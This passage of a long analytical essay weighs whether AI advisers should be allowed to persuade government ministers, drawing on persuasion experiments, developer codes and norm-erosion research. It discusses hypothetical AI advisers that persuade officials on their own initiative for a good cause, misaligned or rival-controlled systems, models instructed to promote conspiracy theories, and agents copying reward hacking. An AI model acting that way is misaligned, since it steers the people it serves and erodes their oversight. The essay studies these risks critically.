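| Humans, listener opposed (Jones and colleagues) | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5, listener opposed (Jones and colleagues) | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
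| All AI models, listener opposed (Jones and colleagues) | 81% | 71% | 1.1 |

The rows for humans and GPT-5 with an opposed listener come from the same experiment. The humans were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question, and they had trouble defending false answers. GPT-5 had much less trouble, but the sample was too small to show that its truth advantage was smaller than theirs.

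The AI was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, but the size of this advantage depended on how confident people were in their first answer. The advantage was almost zero among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the increase came from people who started with the right answer, because confidence made them harder to persuade. At 90% confidence, the AI talked people out of right answers about 60% of the time and out of wrong answers about 77% of the time.

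That suggests the ratio will vary a lot by subject for officials. A minister who used to regulate energy might be hard to talk out of a correct view about the grid, but one who has never read a test report would be near the bottom of the table.

The students also didn't notice bad advisers unless they were told the correct answers. Some had an AI that was wrong in its first four conversations, and others had one that was always right. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, the bad adviser convinced people on the fifth question 61% of the time, against 95% for the good one. When they revealed nothing, the figures were 89% and 90%. This seems to conflict with the quiz, where people became harder to mislead. The results may differ because solo quiz takers knew about 70% of the answers, whereas the students got 49% of their first answers right, about what guessing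 would give. People who know nothing about a subject have nothing to check an adviser against, and ministers often get no feedback on whether the advice was right.

Some of the truth advantage came from the AI models conceding. They conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. Nearly half of the concessions were on a question about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and reaches its final size on day ten, was half that size. The answer is day nine. When the researchers told a model to argue for day five, it conceded 54% of the time.

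Few falsehoods about policy are that easy to expose with arithmetic. GPT-5, the newest model tested, never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then. Excluding the conversations with concessions also shrank the overall truth advantage so much that it could just about be due to chance.

One experiment supports letting the adviser argue. Some people saw only a message from an AI stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. True messages were no more persuasive than false ones. Of the people who had disagreed, 25% accepted a true message and 32% accepted a false one. In full conversations, 81% of such people accepted a true answer and 48% accepted a false one. Jones and colleagues suggest that discussion may expose the strengths of an accurate position. The comparison is imperfect because each adviser was either always right or always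 wrong. But it suggests that if officials forbid AI systems to give reasons, they might lose some of the evidence that helps them tell good advice from bad.

### The same conspiracy theory, argued both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested beliefs that people care about more than quiz answers. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. The researchers classified 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

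The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points or lowering it by 12.9. One participant was 49% confident before the chat that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99% confident afterwards.

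Average shifts aren't probabilities, so they don't give a likelihood ratio directly, but equal shifts in both directions suggest a ratio close to 1. Large shifts look more informative. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. If only shifts that large counted as being convinced, the ratio would be about 2.3. However, part of this gap may come from the scale, because belief started at 55 on average, which left less room for a 40-point rise than for a 40-point fall.

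People also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and said it told them more they hadn't heard before. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading ones (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.37). With the ordinary GPT-4o, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the rise in belief was much smaller, at 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at about 11. This was partly because the model refused to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations and often ended up arguing against it. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% as large as before.

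The remaining effect matters for the grid adviser, who also uses only true statements. The model could no longer invent evidence, but it could still select suggestive facts and leave out their context. Across the first three studies, belief in the theories rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A minister's staff could check every sentence in such a brief, find no errors, and still reach a false conclusion.

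Corrections worked too. After the misleading chats in the first study, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant who had reached 99% on the aircraft theory ended at 10%. This shows that the false beliefs could be reversed, but the correction came immediately, from people who knew exactly what the first AI had said and which parts were false. Nobody would know that after a hostile adviser had spoken privately to a minister. The correction was also a conversation with an AI, so it shows how easily a second system could change the same person's mind again.

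In the last study, the researchers used four newer models and allowed them all to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1. Grok 4 did about as well in both directions, and Gemini 3 Pro was better at lowering belief but still raised it by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when it was instructed to raise it.

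If a minister knew that a persuader was GPT-5.2 with its normal training intact, being convinced would be much better evidence that the persuader was right, because this model would rarely have argued for the false side. But a rival would use one of the other models or change the training, and the minister would need some way to detect this. A model also has to recognise a claim as false before it can refuse to defend it, which is easier for a famous conspiracy theory than for a false claim that a new grid system is safe.

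That study also found a gap between what people believed and what they were willing to say in public. The researchers asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the chat. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by about 24 points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, the share rose by only about nine points, which could be due to chance, even though private beliefs had changed a lot. Perhaps people are more careful with claims they may have to defend. Ministers have to defend their decisions to parliament and the press, so it may be harder to persuade them to make a foolish decision than to believe something false, at least when the decision is public.

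Officials often have to act before many facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), an AI talked to people in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. It reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about seven points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and it also did better than a list of the known facts.

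Almost nothing was known about the gunman in the Trump case, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution. Caution was sensible here, but someone could just as easily urge it to delay a decision that should be made quickly. The experiments show that AI can persuade people when facts are scarce. They tested only arguments against conspiracy theories, so they can't show whether arguing for the truth still makes the AI more persuasive in such cases.

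### More claims, less accuracy

These low ratios may arise partly because listeners respond to how much information they get and have little chance to check it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, then checked the accuracy of some 467,000 of the models' claims. In a commentary in the same issue, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle described AI as effectively, "although not extraordinarily", persuasive.

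The models persuaded best when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. This instruction raised their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, but it also made some of them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of claims that were accurate fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under this one. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average conversation had about six such claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

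The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think it more likely that inaccuracy is a by-product of producing so many claims. Still, listeners didn't penalise the errors. Conversations lasted about nine minutes, which is too short to look up 22 claims.

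Later work suggests that persuasion depends on more than the amount of information. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and newer models, and reused the instruction to rely on facts. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT-5 much less persuasive, with no overall effect. Opinions also didn't change more in conversations with more sources and numbers. They did change more in conversations where the AI urged people to do something, such as call their representative, though the AI may have suggested it because those people were already starting to agree.

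In their second experiment, models also argued for or against a policy, either a $15 federal minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants, always taking the side the person had rejected. Depending on the model, the AI moved 17 to 26% of opponents to support a policy and 8 to 12% of supporters away from it. The two groups were different people, so the gap between those ranges doesn't show which side had the better case. But the same model changed minds both when it argued for a higher minimum wage and when it argued against one, and it can't have been right both times.

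Training can make this worse. If a developer wants an AI to give better advice on hard policy questions, where nobody can look up the answer, the obvious method is to have experts grade its arguments and train it to produce the kind they grade highly. But experts give high grades to arguments that convince them, including wrong ones whose flaws they miss. The training therefore rewards convincing errors along with good reasoning, and raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio as well as the numerator. This can happen without bad intent, so it affects well-meaning advisers too.

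Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting AI replies for persuasiveness made them slightly less accurate. They trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it at each turn to choose, from at least 12 candidates, the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. In open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

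A developer could penalise an AI whenever it convinces an expert of something provably false. That might work in mathematics, but it would be much harder for questions such as whether to delay a deployment, because the developer would need to know the right answer to apply the penalty.

### Whether to ignore a convincing argument

If being convinced is such weak evidence, officials might do better to discount it. Alexander (2019) defends a similar view in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. The essay starts with a friend's complaint that too few people have the basic skill of believing arguments, or accepting a conclusion once someone has proved it to them. Alexander at first agreed, then decided that spreading this skill would be a terrible idea.

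The main example is ancient history. Alexander had read several unorthodox accounts of it, including books about Venus being a comet, and each had seemed practically proven. They couldn't all be true, so Alexander concluded, "I am obviously just gullible in the field of ancient history." The essay's solution is to stop evaluating such arguments and accept what professors of archaeology believe. Alexander found these accounts convincing whether they were true or false, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and ignoring the feeling of conviction lost no information.

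An official could use the same test. A minister might ask the adviser for the best case for delay and then the best case against it, or have a colleague ask for the second without saying why. If both are convincing, the minister has learned not to rely on being convinced about this subject. The test takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to know the adviser's real goals.

But Alexander's solution also needs experts to defer to. Archaeology has professors who have studied the evidence for decades and mostly agree. For a powerful new AI system that nobody has yet put in charge of a grid, there may be no settled expert opinion, and the company's engineers have a stake in the answer. A minister who ignores the adviser's arguments in that case falls back on the existing plan, which reflects the election calendar more than the test results. The policy also blocks true arguments along with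 false ones, which is harmful if the adviser is right and the experts are wrong.

In another essay, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017), Alexander is more hopeful about argument. The essay compares ways of winning disputes by whether they favour the side that is right. Violence favours the stronger side and rhetoric the more skilled speaker, whether or not they are right. Good-faith logical debate gives some advantage to the truth, so Alexander thinks it is worth the effort even when it is slow.

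The two essays are compatible if the truth advantage depends on the setting, as it did in the experiments. It was large when listeners knew the subject, and it grew when the AI could use only accurate claims. It was close to zero when people argued with a fluent AI about something they didn't understand.

A modest advantage can also compound. If three officials are each convinced independently, with a ratio of 1.9 each time, the combined ratio is about 7. The combined ratio may be little better than 1.9 if all three heard the same argument from the same adviser.

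The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and they consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. This is one reason propaganda and advertising so often fail. If Mercier is right, officials already have a working defence, and the experiments may make the danger look greater than it is because participants talk to strangers and have no particular reason to be suspicious.

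Some of the evidence supports this. Quiz takers rejected Claude's wrong answers more than half the time. People who were confident and correct were the hardest to persuade. People were also reluctant to repeat publicly what an AI had told them about a conspiracy. Across the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

But the checks Mercier describes depend on information that listeners may lack. Those who knew nothing about the subject had no beliefs to compare the AI's claims with, and they were also poor at judging its motives. When an AI had argued for wrong answers throughout, students who had seen the correct answers could tell that it was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations.

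None of the people in these experiments were officials either, and it isn't obvious whether officials would be easier or harder to persuade. Ministers have opponents who will attack their mistakes, so they have reason to be careful. But a minister who reverses a decision has to explain why, whereas a quiz taker risks only a small payment and can change their mind without embarrassment. In the conspiracy experiments, more educated people were only slightly harder to persuade. People who trusted AI more were noticeably easier to persuade, and an official who has relied on the same AI adviser for two years presumably trusts AI a good deal.

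Ministers also know some subjects much better than others. Most would quickly spot a false claim about their own party or voters. They would have far more trouble spotting one about how often a control system fails under winter load, which is the kind of question they need an adviser for.

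## How a permitted exception can weaken a shared rule

A minister who can't judge either an AI adviser or its arguments could still follow a simple rule of accepting answers and advice from AI systems but treating any attempt at persuasion as a warning sign. Suppose that 5% of the AI systems advising governments are misaligned or controlled by rivals, and that half of those try to talk officials into decisions. If only 1% of aligned systems do the same, a system that tries to persuade the minister has a 72% chance of being misaligned or rival-controlled. If aligned systems start making exceptions for good causes and 5% of them persuade, that chance falls to 34%. If 30% of them do, it falls to 8%, and about eleven in twelve of the minister's alarms would be about aligned systems.

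Forethought conceded this drawback when it argued that AI systems should act for the public good. How serious it is depends on whether anyone follows such a rule now and whether one exception tends to lead to others.

### What the existing rules forbid

Five texts come closest to a rule. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes how its models should behave. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives Google DeepMind's definitions of good and bad influence. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own MAI models, on which the company opened a consultation in September 2026. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is the only one of the five with legal force. Breaking it can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever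 is higher.

| Text | Honest persuasion | Manipulation | Do good aims excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Permits it, with caution about promoting the model's own views | Forbids it | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Permits it on request, but not for an agenda of the model's own | Forbids it when targeted or large-scale | No |
| Google DeepMind's definitions | Count it as beneficial | Count it as a risk to measure | Unclear |
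| Microsoft's draft code | Main clauses concern human control instead | Forbids hiding actions or information from auditors | No task outranks the code |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Permits it | Forbids it if significant harm is likely | In effect, sometimes |

Anthropic allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and with appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses. These rules would allow the grid adviser's honest case for delay. But Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because a model that talks to so many people could shift a whole society with nudges that would hardly matter from one person. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

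A minister who regulates Anthropic would want to know what happens when Claude's loyalty to the company conflicts with its commitment to building trust. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, complains that the constitution avoids hard questions like this one.

OpenAI comes closest to forbidding persuasion itself. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, it tells models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". In that version, steering includes selective emphasis and omission, so the rule would cover an adviser that gave the minister only the facts in favour of delay.

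Different rules apply to persuasion that a user asks for. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, but models may still write general persuasive material about politics. A campaigner could therefore ask for the best case for delaying the grid deployment and send it to the minister. The model would have to refuse a request to play on that particular minister's fears.

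OpenAI also gives the clearest answer on whether good aims justify an exception. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that models should not pursue it on their own initiative. An AI adviser that persuaded the minister because the country would be better off would be breaking this rule. But outsiders can check compliance only in the models they can use. A reader's comment reproduced in the LessWrong copy of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that a company could give different instructions to a stronger internal model that helps with its lobbying.

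As King describes Google DeepMind's definitions, beneficial persuasion uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest, while harmful manipulation exploits their weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Neither definition covers tricking the minister into a good decision. In an earlier paper from the company, El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues (2024) partly close this gap by separating harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Manipulation can then wrong someone even if it leaves them better off. They also quote a much broader definition of AI persuasion, "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users". A rule against persuasion in this sense would stop the adviser from telling the minister how often the new system failed its tests.

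The company uses its definitions for measurement. King reports nine studies with over 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, in which success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict success in another. The company also tracks whether its models are becoming capable of manipulation that could do severe harm. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks a similar ability, to distort behaviour or beliefs "at scale". Manipulating a minister directly affects only one person, but that minister's decision about the grid may affect everyone in the country.

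Microsoft's draft code would make a covert campaign harder. According to Hennis, models may not obscure the record of their actions, and must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that they may not hide their reasoning. But Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train anything, and the draft does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Microsoft's separate *AI code of conduct* forbids customers from using its AI services for deception or subliminal manipulation.

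Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues for a stricter rule in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*. He says nobody should allow AI agents to campaign in elections. That would rule out honest persuasion too, but it would protect voters rather than ministers.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where these seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. The ban probably wouldn't cover a system that deceived a minister into a harmless decision either. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the ban doesn't protect many of the officials a hostile state would most like to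 persuade.

There is a fairly broad rule against manipulation, at least on paper, but hardly any rule against honestly persuading officials. Human lobbyists do it legally every day, and in many countries the main requirement is disclosure. This weakens step 3 of the objection as it stands, because an exception can't do much damage to a rule that barely exists. A more defensible version is that governments are only now forming habits about AI advisers, so early exceptions could prevent a norm from taking hold.

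### What keeps a norm going

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri says people follow a social norm only if they think that enough others follow it and that enough others believe they ought to. A personal moral rule, such as keeping promises whatever others do, is sturdier. A social norm can collapse if people come to think that others have stopped complying, even if nobody's values have changed.

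An official exemption affects both expectations. Suppose the head of a transport agency thinks it improper for an AI system to persuade officials, but reads that the energy ministry now has permission to use one that does. The agency head learns that a respectable ministry uses such a system and that somebody senior thinks this acceptable, neither of which a secret breach would have revealed.

When people's expectations about what others do conflict with their expectations about what others think is right, the first seem to matter more. In *Do the Right Thing: But Only if Others Do So* (2009), Bicchieri and Xiao had people decide how to split money with a stranger. They told some participants what others had done, some what others thought was right, and some both. When the two messages conflicted, the one about what others had done better predicted participants' choices.

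Norms built on developers' documents are weaker when models don't reliably follow those documents. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Costello and colleagues got Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 to promote conspiracy theories simply by instructing them to. An official who knows this has good reason to think that developers disapprove of manipulation, but less reason to think that their models never manipulate people.

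### How one exemption can bring in everyone

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on a few people's readiness to go first. Suppose one of ten government agencies gets permission to use a persuasive AI adviser. Of the other nine, one will adopt an adviser once one agency has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. The exempt agency's adoption is enough to prompt the first of these. That makes two adopters, which is enough to prompt the next, and so on until all ten agencies have an adviser.

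Now change a single agency. If the most eager one wants to see two adopters instead of one, nothing happens after the exemption.

| Thresholds of the other nine agencies | Exempt agencies | Agencies with persuasive AI at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 5 of 10 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 | 11 of 11 |

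The average threshold is 5 in the first row and 5.1 in the second, so a survey of agencies' attitudes to persuasive AI would find almost no difference between a government where the exemption does not spread and one where it spreads to every agency. The last row is more worrying because a government could grant one exemption, see that nothing went wrong, grant a second on that basis, and lose the rule entirely. A false rumour of a second adopter could have the same effect, at least at first.

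The model makes strong assumptions, including that agencies know how many others have adopted, never change their minds and care equally about what each of the others does. It also assumes that an agency with formal permission counts as an adopter like any other. If the other agencies think "they have a permit and we don't", the count stays at zero and the chain never starts, whatever the thresholds. The main question is therefore whether people see a permitted exception as a breach, which the formula can't determine.

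### What people do when they see a breach

Experiments on small breaches show that seeing signs that others have broken a rule can make people much more likely to break one themselves. *The Spreading of Disorder* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2008) reports the best-known ones, which took place in Groningen in the Netherlands. In one, the researchers attached flyers to bicycles parked in an alley where a sign prohibited graffiti. When the walls were clean, 33% of the cyclists dropped the flyer on the ground or left it on another bicycle, compared with 69% when there was graffiti.

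In another test, the researchers put a fence across an entrance, left a gap in it and put up a sign telling people to go round. A second sign forbade locking bicycles to the fence. When no bicycles were locked to it, 27% of people squeezed through the gap, compared with 82% when four were. The researchers also left an envelope sticking out of a mailbox, with a five-euro note visible inside. 13% of passers-by stole the envelope when the mailbox was clean, and 27% did when it had graffiti on it.

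In each case, people saw one rule broken and broke a different one. If the same happened in government offices, an exception for persuasive AI might also make staff more careless about which papers they show it. But in German field experiments, Keuschnigg and Wolbring (*Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, 2015) found such effects only where people had little to lose by breaking the rule. The effect may therefore be weaker in an agency that could face a parliamentary inquiry than it is for a cyclist deciding whether to drop a flyer.

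People also seem to copy bad examples more than good ones. In *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (2022), Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues let people see whether their peers had followed a norm of generosity. Participants who had nothing in common with their peers copied the breaches and ignored the compliance, so compliance quickly fell. When the researchers gave participants a reason to identify with one another, they copied both, and the decline stopped. Senior officials in one government usually identify with one another to some degree, which is mildly reassuring.

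A single breach may even strengthen a rule. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, put handbills on cars in a parking garage and recorded whether the owners dropped them on the floor. In a littered garage, 32% did, rising to 54% among those who had just seen somebody else drop one. In a clean garage, the corresponding figures were 14% and 6%. Each group had only about 35 people, so the drop in the clean garage amounts to roughly three people and may be due to chance. Still, it is plausible that one piece of litter on a clean floor strengthens the rule by reminding people that nobody else litters there.

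Other evidence goes against the idea that small breaches prepare people for large ones. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis et al., 2017) reports four experiments that tested this directly. Participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they had first taken part in minor corruption. But the experiments concern one person's path into wrongdoing, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when that person's colleagues are watching.

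Breaches might also spread among AI systems. An AI agent that sees another agent reward hack, or earn credit for a task without properly doing it, could start doing the same. AI advisers might learn to persuade ministers in the same way, although that is a different kind of breach. If advisers in different ministries can see one another's work, and one persuades its minister without being penalised, the others could learn to try it, even if every official in the government still disapproves.

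### How the first exception changes the next decision

An exception can also grow without imitation. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh asks how one decision that a person favours can make other people more likely to later take another that the person opposes. He describes several mechanisms, none of which requires anyone to confuse the two decisions.

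Allowing a limited use of a technology can make wider use cheaper. Volokh's example is a city that puts up street cameras for a limited purpose. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition or a permanent archive costs much less than it would have from scratch. A persuasive AI adviser needs access to the minister's papers and diary, a security clearance and staff who know how to work with it. After the energy ministry has set all that up for one decision about the grid, it can use the adviser on the next decision with little extra work. A rival that gained control of the adviser would get the same access, clearance and trained staff without having to set up any of it.

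The first decision can also change what people think is right. Many people have no settled opinion on a new question and take the law's permission as a sign that the practice is acceptable. Officials who join the ministry after the exemption will never have worked there without a persuasive adviser, and they might find the old rule outdated.

People also tend to compare each new request with the last one. Delaying a dangerous grid system by six months looks like a strong case for allowing persuasion. The next request might concern hospital software that is nearly as dangerous, and the one after that a rail contract that is nearly as important as the software. Few people will think any one of these small steps is worth opposing, although they would have rejected the tenth request outright if it had come first.

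Majority voting can even produce a result that a majority dislikes. Imagine a legislature with 100 members and three options: ban AI persuasion of officials, allow it only for certified systems, or allow it for all systems. The members rank the options as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Certified only | Ban | Allow all |
| 30 | Ban | Allow all | Certified only |
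| 30 | Allow all | Certified only | Ban |

The second group wants a ban but thinks that allowing only a few favoured companies would be worse than allowing all of them. The legislature starts with a ban and votes 70 to 30 to allow certified systems. The excluded companies then demand the same right, and the legislature votes 60 to 40 to allow all systems. Yet 70 of the 100 members prefer the original ban to this outcome, including the 40 who proposed the careful exception and like this outcome least.

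A third vote could restore the ban, but by then ministries may depend on the systems, and the companies that sell them will have money to spend on keeping them legal.

Volokh explains how slippery slopes can work but doesn't show that this exception would start one. The same mechanisms can also work against exceptions. If the first exemption ends in a scandal, attitudes will harden. A ban on AI persuasion could also make it easier to ban AI advice altogether, since the staff who check for persuasion could check for advice too. The country would then lose the help that MacAskill and Moorhouse want leaders to have. Anyone who opposes the exception because of what it might lead to should be equally worried that the ban could expand.

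### Why each exception looks justified to whoever makes it

If a rule allows exceptions for good causes, someone has to decide which causes are good enough. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argues that people who tell well-meant lies judge this badly, because they overrate the good the lie will do and the chance that it will stay hidden, and underrate the harm to the people they deceive. She adds that they barely consider the damage to general trust, which falls mostly on others. Bok's remedy is to ask whether the liar could defend the lie in public to reasonable people, including the people it would deceive.

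The grid adviser tells no lies, so Bok's case against lying doesn't apply to it, but the bias might still affect it. Suppose that persuading the minister benefits the country by 10 units but harms each of 30 ministries by half a unit, because persuasion becomes a slightly less reliable warning sign. The total harm is 15 units, so the adviser should stay silent. An adviser that counts only the harm to its own ministry compares 10 with 0.5 and goes ahead.

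An aligned adviser would try to count all 15 units. But the gain is specific and backed by test results, while the losses are tiny and spread across other buildings that the adviser will never see. Its estimate of the total loss could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough here to reverse the answer. Unlike human liars, copies of one model advising all 30 ministries will also tend to reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, so what each copy treats as a single exception is in effect a policy for all 30.

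An exception made for a good cause can harm people who had no part in the decision. In 2011, the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The story came out that July, and the Taliban used it in propaganda against vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimates that vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39% in districts with more support for Islamist parties, compared with districts with less. Whoever approved the operation presumably thought finding bin Laden was a good enough cause, and perhaps it was, but children missed vaccinations as a result.

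The comparison with the grid adviser is imperfect, since the CIA's campaign was a deception and made people too suspicious, whereas the objection is that officials will become too trusting. But the comparison does hold for how the harm came about. A well-meant exception removed people's reason to believe that vaccinators were only there to vaccinate, and a hostile persuader exploited that. In 2014, the White House promised that the CIA would stop using vaccination programmes as cover.

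### Exceptions that stayed small

Exceptions to a shared rule don't always spread. Psychologists often deceive the people in their experiments, for example about what a study is testing. Economists almost never allow this, for a reason much like step 3 of the objection. They argue that participants' trust is a shared resource, and that every researcher who deceives people uses some of it up. The psychologists' exception hasn't spread to the economists, even though the two groups have worked on the same campuses for decades, sometimes with the same students.

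The students' trust has held up fairly well too. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested it in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008) by deceiving some participants, telling them so afterwards and inviting everyone back for another study. The deception changed which people returned and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. The researchers concluded that this gave qualified support to the economists' ban. Barrera and Simpson ran two similar experiments in *Much Ado About Deception* (2012), one on people who had been deceived and one on people who had only heard about the deception. They found that neither experience affected the validity of later results. So this exception seems to have done modest damage at most.

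Psychology research permits deception within unusually clear limits. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows it only if the value of the study justifies it and no honest method would work, and forbids deceiving people about expected pain or severe distress. An ethics committee with no stake in the result normally approves the plan first. Afterwards, the researchers tell each participant what they did, and they describe the method when they publish. A student who takes part in such a study learns that psychologists sometimes deceive people in laboratories, which gives the student no reason to conclude that their doctor deceives people too.

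Diplomats in New York are a less tidy case, but they are officials. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking tickets. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets over five years, with fines of over $18 million. Kuwait's diplomats averaged roughly 250 a year each, while those from Norway, Sweden and the UK had none. All of them had the same exemption, but many didn't use it, apparently because they had brought stronger norms from home. When the city began to take away the diplomatic plates of cars with more than three unpaid tickets, violations fell by almost 98%.

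The city could do this because every breach produced a ticket with a number plate on it. Seeing the breaches would not have been enough, since everyone could see the diplomats' cars for five years, just as everyone in Groningen could see the graffiti. People imitate breaches they see go unpunished, but are much less likely to do so when a known authority promptly responds.

The government could give the grid adviser's exception a clear boundary by limiting its subject and duration, for example to the safety of this one deployment until the end of winter. "Honest persuasion in a good cause" would be a poor boundary because every system, including the hostile ones, would claim to be inside it. The government could also name an authority to grant the exception, which leaves the question of what checks that authority could run. The hardest part would be letting other agencies see how the exception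 was used. A minister who changed course after talking to an AI adviser would have a strong incentive to present the decision as their own, and other agencies would then have no way to tell whether the adviser had stayed within its permission.

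## How good advice can lower an official's guard

Even if no other agency learned of the grid adviser's exception, the minister would remember how it turned out. Suppose the minister gives way, the company finds a serious fault in January and the country avoids a blackout. The next time an AI system presses for a change of course, the minister will have good reason to listen and be less inclined to check. According to step 4 of the objection, this makes a hostile persuader's job easier.

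Psychologists have studied a similar problem, automation bias, for decades. It is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount evidence against what it recommends. As *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains, this leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the system didn't flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the armed forces, which traces the bias to how people divide their attention. Busy people watch a machine less closely if it usually works.

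Good advice could weaken an official's defences in several ways. Officials may stop checking advice because their checks keep finding no errors. They may extend their trust in one system to others that look or sound like it. They may also lose the ability to judge for themselves because they no longer practise it.

### How much officials already use AI

Some officials already use AI heavily. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, published in April 2026 by the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure ideas. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister at all. If officials don't count thinking with a chatbot as official use, government figures will understate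 how much they use AI.

Others use it much less. In the summer of 2025, the UK government's own assistant, Redbox, had over 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The Ministry of Justice also arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT. In the war against Iran, the US military reportedly used an AI system called Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

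### When checking no longer seems worth it

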